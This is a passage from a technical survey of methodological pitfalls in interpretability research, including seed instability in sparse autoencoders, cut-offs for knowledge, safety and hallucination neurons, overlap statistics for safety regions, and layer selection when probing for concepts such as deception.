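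In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE limited to an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. An analyst who chose the dictionary with the lower error would therefore have rejected the correct one. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also blended features, but many stayed correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. Their evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true L0 for a language model. They look for the L0 at which the dictionary's directions overlap least. This was the true L0 in their artificial data, and in Gemma 2 2B it coincided with the L0 at which probes that use only a few SAE features performed best.

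### Same data, different seed

Training starts from random weights, and researchers can easily overlook the choice of seed that generates them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only this seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

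SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with 32,768 features in the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight SAEs.

A feature can look convincing even when an SAE trained with a different seed has no match for it. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and this description predicted where the feature was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in an SAE trained with another seed responded to short runs of characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the first SAE would have had no reason to doubt the feature.

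Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and larger k, and rose with longer training. L1 SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 SAEs. In Pythia-160M, the average similarity between matched TopK features was about 0.80.

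Several choices could explain the disagreement. Song and colleagues averaged similarities instead of counting features above a cut-off, and they compared only decoder directions. They also tuned each type of SAE for the highest consistency before comparing them. Their L1 SAEs had more features that were rarely active, and such features tend to match poorly. Among TopK features, average similarity ranged from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent.

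Later evidence mostly supports Paulo and Belrose. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared several types of SAE in GPT-2 with the same dictionary size. With about 60 active features, 81% of L1 features reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% for TopK. But an analyst who chooses L1 for its stability gives up some reconstruction accuracy, because the L1 SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

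Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the share of TopK features that almost never reappear grew from 5% to 12% as k rose from 32 to 80. An analyst who tuned k only for agreement between seeds would therefore tend to choose small values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found blended features at small values of k, so several SAEs can agree because they all make the same mistake.

### Order among the unstable features

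To study individual features, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated how often it reappeared:

p = (number of other SAEs with a direction at cosine 0.7 or more) / 95

A feature counted as stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if p was at most 0.05. About half of the features were stable and a tenth were unstable.

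They then deleted random groups of features from the SAE's reconstruction. Unstable features are active less often, so they deleted four of them for every stable one. Deleting the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

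The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same space in every SAE. Two SAEs can describe the same space with different axes. For example, a direction midway between three perpendicular axes has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it fails the 0.7 test even though it lies in the same space. In artificial data, SAEs reliably found 80 features with independent directions, but 20 others that shared a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

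This mechanism probably accounts for some of the instability, but it is hard to say how much. The space of the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and two spaces that large overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

### The most important features can be the least reproducible

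Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked TopK features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In seven of ten models, the top-ranked features reappeared less reliably across runs than other features, the opposite of what we would expect if stable features carried most of the signal. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

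They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. Because of them, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activations. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction in many equally good ways. Suppose the activation is (10, 0), with the dominant direction first. One feature along (1, 0) with strength 10 can reconstruct it, and so can two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) with strengths of about 7.1, because their second components cancel. If the analyst ablates one of the pair, the reconstruction becomes (5, 5) or (5, −5), which adds a large error in a dimension that was zero. Both features therefore look vital, although another seed might have produced neither.

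The L1 penalty favors the single feature, because it is 10λ for that feature and 14.1λ for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in all the affected models. For an existing SAE, analysts can leave out of the ranking any features that point partly along that direction, which gave shares of 77.5% to 96%.

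These results don't contradict those of Gerasimov and colleagues. The troublesome features make up only about 1% of the dictionary, so random groups contain few of them, but the top 50 features kept in a localization study may consist almost entirely of them. For the same reason, massive activations explain only part of the seed dependence. After the repair, still only 44% to 68% of the whole dictionary had a match.

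The choice of ablation can hide the problem. Delisle and Tan also ranked GPT-2's features by the effect of replacing each one's strength, only where the feature was active, with random values from its own range. With this ranking, 83% of the top 50 had a match even without repair. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% did.

### Tests with known features

When researchers generate data from known features, they can compare an SAE's features with the true ones instead of with another SAE's. Song and colleagues generated data with eight active features per example and trained TopK SAEs with k from 2 to 16. Recovery of the true features was best at k = 8 and fell faster below that value than above it. They suggest choosing k slightly too high when the true value is unknown.

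This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, but it is weak evidence by itself because the data also had eight dimensions. Any eight independent directions can reproduce any point in eight dimensions exactly, so the true features are not the only exact solution. The peak at 8 could reflect the number of dimensions, the number of active features, or both.

Song and colleagues also varied the dictionary size. With 160 slots for 80 true features, the learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones but only 0.77 to those from another run, because several learned features could represent the same true one. With 80 slots for 800 true features, the similarities were 0.75 and 0.60. Learned features can therefore differ between seeds when the dictionary is too large as well as when it is too small.

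Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran a preregistered test with the definitions of success fixed in advance. The data had 256 true features in 64 dimensions, with up to about eight active at once. In most settings, some features appeared only alongside a "parent" feature, and theory suggests that an SAE should merge such pairs. Plascencia trained L1 SAEs under ten combinations of penalty, dictionary size and share of these pairs, with 20 seeds each. Full recovery required every true feature to have its own learned feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

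None of the 200 SAEs recovered the full set, and none merged a pair. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but only 0.42% of the true features had a match. The sparsity penalty and the dictionary size both affected the result. Of the five penalties, the second strongest gave the best alignment. Doubling the dictionary to 512 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6% at the one penalty where Plascencia tested it. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common procedure, covered all 165 planned combinations. None of them recovered the full set either, although a third had only 128 features, too few to do so.

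Requiring all 256 features is a strict standard, and the number recovered also depends on the 0.95 threshold for a match. At the best penalty for 256-feature SAEs, about one true feature per run had a match at 0.95, while 23 had one at 0.90 or above. Even 23 out of 256 is poor recovery. Plascencia had fixed the threshold in advance, which ruled out lowering it after seeing the results.

The study shows that near-perfect reconstruction is no evidence that an SAE has found the right features. It does not show that SAEs fail at the right sparsity, because the ones tested never reached it. Their features were active 10 to 28 times as often as the true ones, and the strongest penalty did not bring that down. The study also used only one set of true features and only the plain L1 design.

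### Which token to ablate

Even with a fixed dictionary, an analyst measuring a feature's importance has to choose where to ablate it. A feature may be active at a hundred tokens in a test set, and researchers usually pick the one where it is strongest. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the location of this peak depends on the SAE.

Suppose two SAEs contain the same feature for French cities, and in both SAEs ablating it changes the output by 2.0 at "Paris" and by 0.5 at "Lyon". If the feature is strongest at "Paris" in one SAE and at "Lyon" in the other, an analyst who measures the effect only at the strongest token will report a fourfold difference between features that have the same effect at every token.

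Noël compared six SAEs that Google had released for Gemma 2 2B. Depending on the pair of SAEs, matched features were strongest at the same token only 30% to 48% of the time. Using more text is likely to lower this agreement, because it gives each feature more tokens where it could peak. In a separate set of SAEs that Noël trained, agreement fell from 18% to 10% as the test set grew sixteenfold.

Those SAEs started from the same weights, and each differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or k. When Noël measured effects at each SAE's own strongest tokens, 7.6% of the variance in effects came from features that seemed to matter more in one SAE than in another. At tokens common to all the SAEs, that share fell to about zero. In Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with another reasonable rule for choosing the common tokens.

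Using the same tokens makes the comparison fairer, but these shares were already small. Differences between tokens for the same feature in the same SAE accounted for 67.4% of the variance. In a localization study, measuring a feature at one token and reporting the result as the feature's importance is the more serious mistake.

Results can also depend on how effects are scaled. Ablating a strong feature changes the activation more than ablating a weak one, so an analyst may divide each effect by the size of the activation change. In one comparison, rarely active features had about 0.68 times the effect of a control group before this adjustment and 1.69 times after it. Both differences were statistically significant, so two analysts who each ran only one of these analyses could have confidently reached opposite conclusions.

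### Can the localization outlast the features?

A conclusion drawn from SAE features might hold across seeds even if the individual features change. Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) make a claim of this kind in *PHYSSAE* about physics-informed neural networks, small networks that learn to solve an equation such as the one for heat flow. They trained three SAEs on each network. After matching, the average cosine similarity between features from different seeds was 0.35, and only 1.5% of features had a match above 0.7.

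They then picked the feature that best tracked a physical quantity, removed it from the network's activations and mapped where the output changed. On average, 80% of the change fell within 32% of the region of space and time that the network covers. When they instead removed principal components, a standard alternative to SAE features, the same share of the change took up 59% of the region. They conclude that this concentration is a property of the network, not of any particular SAE.

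Their experiment doesn't test that conclusion, because they measured stability across separately trained networks instead of across SAE seeds. They describe the concentration as stable, with a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their main results list spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. Their control is also discouraging, because by their own definition the chosen features had less concentrated effects than other features of similar strength on four of the six equations. They also use "localized" to describe where in space and time the output changes, rather than which part of the network produces it.

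A direct test would be to train several SAEs on one network, pick features from each by the same rule, and compare the effects of ablating them. Gerasimov and colleagues found shared subspaces, which gives some reason to expect that claims about groups of features would hold more consistently across SAEs than claims about single features. If two SAEs divide the same space along different axes, ablating the whole group should remove much the same information in both, even though no feature in one has a counterpart in the other.

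## Cut-offs for neurons and weights said to hold a behavior

Many researchers attribute a behavior to the model's own neurons or weights instead of using a dictionary. Their papers describe "knowledge neurons", "safety neurons" and "hallucination neurons". In most of these papers, researchers score every unit for its link to the behavior, apply the name to the short list of units above a cut-off, then switch those units off or rescale them and observe the effect.

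### About four neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks. On prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __", they raised each MLP neuron from zero to its normal activation in 20 steps and averaged the slopes of the correct answer's probability, much as EAP-IG does for edges. They kept neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score on that prompt. To filter out neurons that respond only to the wording, they kept only those that met this cut-off on more than 70% of the prompts for the same fact. If needed, they adjusted the 70% in steps of five points until the average number of neurons kept was between two and five.

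Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in BERT. This average is little evidence about BERT, because the procedure adjusts itself until it gets a number like that. Choosing neurons by a cruder score, their activation, gave an average of 3.96. Setting the chosen neurons to zero provides better evidence, since this lowered the correct answer's probability by 29% on average for neurons chosen with the main score, but by only 1.5% for those chosen with the cruder one.

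In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to grammar, such as choosing "these" rather than "this" before a plural noun. They found one neuron for singular and another for plural. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammatical number was about as localized as facts. Because those measures depend on the two adjustable cut-offs, Niu and colleagues added a measure without one. It compares the full pattern of scores across prompts and equals 1 if the patterns are proportional and 0 if they are all at right angles. Facts and grammar fell in the same range on this measure too.

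Switching off the grammar neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices. An answer can still rank first after its probability drops by 29%, for example from 0.60 to 0.43. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge, partly because the plural neuron also affected "scattered", a word that only tends to appear with plurals.

This is a good objection to the word "knowledge" but a weaker one to localization. BERT has to keep track of grammatical number, and switching off the plural neuron also affected words like "several" and "both", which the search had not included. The grammar test shows that the method isn't specific to facts, but not that it finds neurons for behaviors that have none.

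### Where to draw the line

The share of neurons or weights that researchers keep varies widely. Dai and colleagues kept about 0.01% of BERT's neurons per fact. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that intervening on about 5% of neurons can restore 90% of a model's safety performance. Another method keeps 20% of the weights it scores. These studies cover different behaviors and models, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but each one partly reflects the cut-off the researchers chose.

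Researchers also decide whether to apply the cut-off to the whole model or to each layer separately. Suppose the scores in one layer go up to 10 and those in another only up to 1. A cut-off for the whole model may select nothing from the second layer, while keeping the top 1% of each layer always selects some from both. Finding safety neurons in every layer with a per-layer cut-off is therefore not evidence that safety is spread throughout the model.

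The same problem affects cut-offs based on standard deviations. If the scores of a layer's 8,192 neurons are normally distributed noise, about 11 neurons will still score more than three standard deviations above the average.

Researchers also choose the contrast dataset. A neuron that is more active on harmful requests than on science questions might respond to harm, but it might also respond to commands, short sentences or the word "how". The name they give the neuron depends on which of these explanations they have ruled out.

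Finally, some researchers exclude units that the model needs for ordinary tasks from the set they select. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), for example, excludes neurons that are also active on normal prompts, to filter out those that handle language in general. But Chen and colleagues found that the key neurons for safety and helpfulness overlap significantly and that the two behaviors need different activation patterns in the shared neurons. This exclusion could therefore discard neurons that matter for safety.

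### Four methods on ten datasets

If a model has a safety region, researchers should find roughly the same one whichever harmful prompts they use. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with four published methods. For each of the three methods that score individual units, they took the original study's dataset, added nine new ones of the same size, and found a region with each. They then measured agreement with a ten-way version of the Jaccard index:

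ten-way overlap = |R₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ … ∩ R₉| / |R₀ ∪ R₁ ∪ … ∪ R₉|

They also ran the same method on ordinary prompts to find a "utility region", subtracted it from all ten regions and recalculated the overlap. The table lists one method's two scoring rules, SNIP and Wanda, separately. NLSR scores the weights of a LoRA, a small trainable add-on to a frozen model.

| Scoring rule | Unit | Units kept | Ten-way overlap | After subtracting the utility region |
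|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weight | Top 1–9% of each weight matrix | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weight | Top 1–9% of each weight matrix | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Row or column of a weight matrix | Top 1,000 or 2,000 per matrix, on every prompt | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weight in a LoRA | Top 20% | 0.39, 0.45 and 0.01 | 0.08, 0.09 and 0.001 |

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the scoring rule affected the overlap more than the percentage of weights kept did. Keeping 9% of the weights instead of 1% raised SNIP's overlap from 0.29 to 0.42, while switching from SNIP to Wanda at 1% raised it to 0.57. SNIP scores a weight by its effect on the loss and Wanda by its effect on the output, and both are reasonable ways to measure importance.

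The overlap of 0.01 comes from NLSR on a Mistral model. A difference in the type of harm is unlikely to explain it, because all ten datasets for NLSR came from the same collection of prompts. The cause could be the LoRA, which stores its change to the model as the product of two small matrices. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product, so two training runs could learn the same change but have their largest entries in different places. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and the other two models had overlaps of 0.39 and 0.45, so such a low figure isn't inevitable.

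Subtracting the utility region lowered the overlap sharply, which means that the stable part of each region consisted disproportionately of units that also matter on ordinary prompts. Suppose 50 of 100 units are in all ten regions, for an overlap of 0.5. If the utility region contains 40 of those 50 and 10 of the others, subtracting it leaves 50 units, of which 10 are in all ten regions, and the overlap falls to 0.2.

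Safety-specific units may still exist. Units that score highly on everything are probably far above the cut-off, so removing them leaves a larger share of borderline units. Those borderline units would be less stable even in a model with a real safety region.

The fourth method, SafeLayer, is meant to locate a block of consecutive layers. Its first stage compares the model's internal responses to harmful and ordinary questions, which start to diverge in the middle layers. Li and colleagues reproduced this pattern, and so the block's rough location, with all ten datasets. The second stage uses refusals of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as "How to kill a Python process?", to find where the block ends. The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so Li and colleagues tried keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge, but neither reproduced the published results. With the GPT-4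 judge, three datasets also gave inconsistent boundaries. In Llama 3, the candidates were layers 13, 16 and 28.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

An overlap of 0.3 sounds low, but the overlap expected by chance depends on the number of sets as well as their size. If two random sets each contain a fraction q of all units, they share q² of the units and together cover 2q − q². Their expected overlap is therefore about

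q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

This is 0.5% for q = 1% and 11% for q = 20%.

For ten random sets, the corresponding figure is

q¹⁰ / (1 − (1 − q)¹⁰)

With q = 20%, this is about one in nine million. Every overlap in the table is far above chance. NLSR's 0.01 is tens of thousands of times the overlap expected of random regions, but it would look lower than chance to someone who compared it with the pairwise figure of 11%.

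Random sets are an easy baseline to beat because some weights matter for almost anything the model does. Regions found with ordinary prompts are a stricter baseline, and the drop after subtraction suggests that much of the overlap would disappear with this baseline.

Ten-way overlap is also much stricter than pairwise overlap when the sets are not random, because each added dataset can only remove units from the intersection and add units to the union. Suppose a model has 1,000 candidate units, and each dataset's region independently includes each unit with 95% probability. Two regions will share about 902 of the 998 units in their union, an overlap of 0.90. All ten will share only about 599 of 1,000, an overlap of 0.60. An analyst could therefore describe the same regions as 90% or 60% consistent, depending on which overlap they report.

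By the same arithmetic, a ten-way overlap of 0.28 corresponds to a pairwise overlap of about 0.79. This conversion is rough because real datasets aren't interchangeable. Li and colleagues ran SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and subtracted the utility region. When they added one of the new datasets last, the overlap fell by only 3.3% and seemed to have leveled off, but when they added the original study's dataset last, it fell by 23.7%. The nine new datasets came from one source and were nearly identical in meaning, while the original differed slightly.

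Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered a single type of harm. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar meanings gave more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations are imprecise because five types of harm give only ten pairs of datasets, and each dataset appears in four of them. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were lower, at 0.12 to 0.28.

### Why NeST reports 90%

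*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much more stable safety neurons. NeST is a method for strengthening a model's refusals by training only selected MLP neurons. It selects them by recording each neuron's strongest activation on each prompt and training a linear probe in every layer to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. It keeps neurons whose probe weight is positive and, by default, more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.

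Behrouzi and colleagues repeated the selection in ten models with two different sets of harmful prompts. The two lists of neurons had an average Jaccard index of 0.902, and the index was above 0.9 in six of the ten models. If the probe weights followed a bell curve, the cut-off would keep about 0.13% of neurons, and two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.0007, so chance can't explain the agreement.

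Part of the disagreement with Li and colleagues is only apparent, because a pairwise overlap of 0.90 and a ten-way overlap of 0.60 can describe equally stable regions. SafeNeuron's ten-way overlaps of 0.48 to 0.62 are in that range. But NeST selects neurons that distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, so it may be fairer to compare it with SafeNeuron after subtraction. Those ten-way overlaps are 0.14 to 0.19, equivalent to pairwise overlaps of only about 0.70 to 0.73.

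NeST's test also changed less, because Behrouzi and colleagues used the same benign prompts both times, taken from a collection of reasoning questions. If the probe partly learned to tell reasoning questions from everything else, it would select many of the same neurons whichever harmful prompts it was trained on. Replacing the benign prompts as well would test this.

When Behrouzi and colleagues changed only the probe's random seed and kept all the prompts fixed, the average index was 0.768, lower than the index across datasets in nine of the ten models. This is odd, because new harmful prompts should change the selection at least as much as a new seed does. The likely explanation is that the dataset test used the same seed for both runs. If so, the 0.902 measures agreement between analysts who use the same seed, and changing both the seed and the prompts would probably bring it below 0.8.

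Behrouzi and colleagues plausibly attribute the variation between seeds mainly to neurons near the cut-off, but they don't report how the overlap between seeds changes with the cut-off. They did test how the cut-off affects the safety training, and two standard deviations gave better average results than the default of three. Neurons just below the default cut-off were therefore still useful to train, although a larger set also gives the training more neurons to adjust.

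The methods also differ in their units and scores, and nobody has run NeST's selection on Li and colleagues' ten datasets. So far, the evidence supports a stable set of neurons for distinguishing the specific harmful and benign prompts tested, which is a narrower claim than a stable safety region.

### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict hallucination, in which a model states something false or invented as if it were true. They asked six models trivia questions, measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model answered, and trained a classifier to separate false answers from correct ones. An L1 penalty on the classifier's weights left fewer than 0.1% of neurons with a nonzero weight, and they took these to be the hallucination neurons.

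The strength of the penalty serves as the cut-off here. Gao and colleagues define the neurons as those with nonzero weights in one place and positive weights in another, so the rule for what counts is slightly unclear. In Gemma 3 4B, a classifier using these neurons was right on 76.9% of trivia answers, while one using the same number of random neurons was right on 62.0%, so some of the signal lies outside the named set.

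An L1 penalty is a poor way to locate a behavior when neurons are correlated. Suppose two neurons carry the same information. Giving one a weight of 1 incurs the same penalty as giving each a weight of 0.5, so small chance variations in the data can determine which of them the classifier keeps. An L2 penalty squares the weights, so it is lower when the two neurons share the weight (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5) than when one neuron has all of it (1² = 1).

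Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* by repeating the search in Gemma 3 4B on general trivia, biomedical questions and web questions. They found 10, 8 and 4 neurons, respectively, out of 348,160.

| Test | Trivia | Biomedical | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons closely correlated with one outside the list | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average Jaccard index between bootstrap samples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
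| Share of the list also selected with an L2 penalty | 10% | 25% | 0% |

No neuron was on all three lists. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four, for an index of 0.29, and the biomedical and web lists shared none. Cavus and colleagues compared these overlaps with random selection and got p = 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the four shared neurons. But random selection would produce so little overlap that even the single neuron shared by the trivia and web lists gives p = 0.0001. Such p-values rule out pure chance but don't show that the lists describe the same mechanism.

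The neurons predicted hallucinations with AUCs of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.63. Cavus and colleagues' task was easier than Gao and colleagues' in one respect, because it included only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none.

The causal effect was small. Switching off the trivia neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the trivia neurons. If the trivia neurons caused hallucinations, switching them off should also have raised accuracy, not lowered it. This result doesn't directly contradict that of Gao and colleagues, who instead measured how readily the model goes along with false premises and misleading context.

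Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) ran a broader test in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, using five models and six subjects, including law, finance and code. Classifiers had an average AUC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on the others, only slightly better than guessing. Switching off the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

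Vaddi and Vaddi's lists of neurons were also unstable. When only the random seed changed, the lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.467, which for lists of equal size means that more than a third of the neurons change with the seed. Vaddi and Vaddi nonetheless take this overlap as confirmation that the neurons reflect genuine signal. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering also changed the list, which shrank from 131 neurons to 55 in one case and grew from 71 to 171 in another.

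Cavus and colleagues found much better transfer, with their trivia classifier reaching an AUC of 0.87 on biomedical questions and 0.72 on web questions. The choice of datasets probably explains much of the difference. All three of their datasets ask for facts, while Vaddi and Vaddi also counted it as a hallucination when a model misjudged the sentiment of a financial sentence or missed a flaw in code. Few people would call these errors hallucinations, and there is little reason to expect the same neurons to predict both them and factual errors.

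## Layer choice and probe design in probing studies

The hallucination studies used classifiers to pick out neurons, but researchers more often train a separate probe on each layer, compare the accuracies, and name the layer where the model represents a concept. To do this, they have to decide what kind of probe to train, which token to read, which layers to search, and what criterion to use for selecting a layer.

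### From a curve to a location

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, followed the usual procedure. They generated 11,854 short texts, half of which expressed ambition, ran them through Llama-3-8B and saved the activations from every layer. They then trained linear probes on each layer. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, p is the estimated probability that the text expresses ambition, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the constant b and the weights w, one for each of the activation's 4,096 numbers. Abdelwahab and colleagues used 70% of the texts for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for measuring accuracy. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

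A localization claim usually rests on the layer where a probe performs best. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work that probed models instructed to tell the truth or to deceive. The probes predicted the model's answer best around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B. Researchers could easily go from this result to claiming that Llama represents deception at layer 14.

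Several layers often have nearly the same top probe score, which makes it hard to single one out. The residual stream accumulates information, so what the model forms at layer 11 is usually still readable at layer 20. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B and got an AUC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, with 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. They chose the earliest layer with the highest score, which was layer 12. An analyst who treated a difference of 0.004 as a tie could have chosen any of the ten layers. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which linear probes for 164 concepts had a median accuracy of at least 0.998 in trained models, too close to the ceiling to use for ranking a model's layers.

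### Four rules, four layers

Suppose an analyst trains a probe at every fourth layer and checks how similar each probe's direction, w, is to the next probe's.

| Layer | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Cosine with the direction four layers later | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Four layers are reasonable choices, depending on the question. Accuracy rises most steeply at layer 12, so that layer is the best guess at where the model adds most of the information. Layer 16 is the first within 0.01 of peak accuracy, so it is where a probe can first read nearly all of the information. Accuracy peaks at layer 20, which suits a developer who wants an accurate monitor. The probe's direction has settled by layer 24, which makes that layer a good starting point for a developer who wants a single probe that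 works at several layers.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pick the layer where the probe's average raw score on positive examples, rather than its accuracy, rises most steeply. They call this layer the belief point. For truthfulness, the belief point was layer 14 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B but layer 1 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B. The average score at that layer in Llama was only 0.11, compared with 0.43 at the belief point for toxicity. Every curve has a steepest step, even one that hardly rises, so the rule will return a layer whether or not the concept emerges there.

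Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, argues for measuring a concept's direction at a layer where it has settled, and criticizes studies that sweep a range of layers and report the best. Henry measured the directions of 17 concepts, such as deception and sarcasm, in 29 models. The direction at a given layer was the average activation for sentences that express the concept minus the average for sentences that don't. Henry then compared the directions at the first and last layers of a stretch around each peak in how well the two groups separate. Their average cosine similarity was 0.285, whereas two estimates at the same layer from separate halves of the data had a similarity of about 0.97. Two analysts who both report "the deception direction" may therefore have found quite different directions if they used different layers.

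To see whether settling matters, Henry removed the concept's direction either at the peaks or just after these stretches end, and measured how well the two groups still separated at the final layer. Removal after the stretch reduced separation more in 341 of 493 cases (69.2%), but those layers are also deeper, so the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild what it lost. When Henry compared the settled layers with other layers at matched depths, removal at the settled layers had the larger effect only 53.3% of the time, no better than chance. Henry also tried eight combinations of model list and averaging method on subsets of the models. Only the paper's own combination gave a significant result (p = 0.037). An author who had run only that one could have reported a real benefit from settling, but Henry ran all eight and concluded that the advantage comes from depth.

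The range of layers an analyst searches can also determine the result. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models for properties of words, such as the last letter of "cat". When the prompt asked for the last letter, probe accuracy at the final token had a bump about 10% of the way through the model, which was similar in models of every size. Accuracy rose again past the halfway point, much further in large models than in small ones. In a small model, accuracy could be highest in one of the first few layers. An analyst who searched only the first quarter of each model would have concluded that size makes no difference, while one who searched the second half would have found a clear effect.

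Finally, the data used to choose a layer may not match the data the probe is meant to work on. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a general validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two published lie-detection probes. Both probes did poorly at those layers on most tests, so the main results used layers 22 and 36, chosen with role-play data. Performance still varied by test. One probe's scores on five tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.65 at layer 4 and from 0.17 to 0.86 at layer 22.

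### The best of 32 layers

Picking the best of many layers also inflates its accuracy. Suppose a model has 32 layers, the probe at every layer has a true accuracy of 0.70, and the test set has 200 items. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.032

The highest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.07 standard errors above the mean. The best layer's measured accuracy would therefore be about 0.70 + 2.07 × 0.032, or 0.77.

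Real errors are correlated across layers, because every probe is tested on the same 200 items and neighboring layers have similar activations. If the errors at any two layers have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 0.067 to 0.030, and the best layer appears to have an accuracy of 0.73.

The usual remedy is to choose the layer on one set of data and measure its accuracy on another. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much this matters for networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. For each network and task, they calculated

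penalty = highest test score at any layer − test score of the layer that did best on validation data

The penalty averaged 0.034 over 36 cases and reached 0.191 in one. In nine cases, a middle layer looked better than the output layer when chosen on test data but worse when chosen on validation data. One of these reversals came from a test set of 159 five-second recordings from just four people, so it isn't surprising that the middle layer's advantage disappeared.

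This penalty can include accuracy lost by choosing a worse layer as well as inflation in the test peak. Suppose two layers have true accuracies of 0.72 and 0.70, and the test set measures both perfectly. If noise in the validation data favors the second layer, the penalty is 0.02 even though the test peak was accurate. With small validation sets, some of the 0.034 probably comes from choosing a worse layer.

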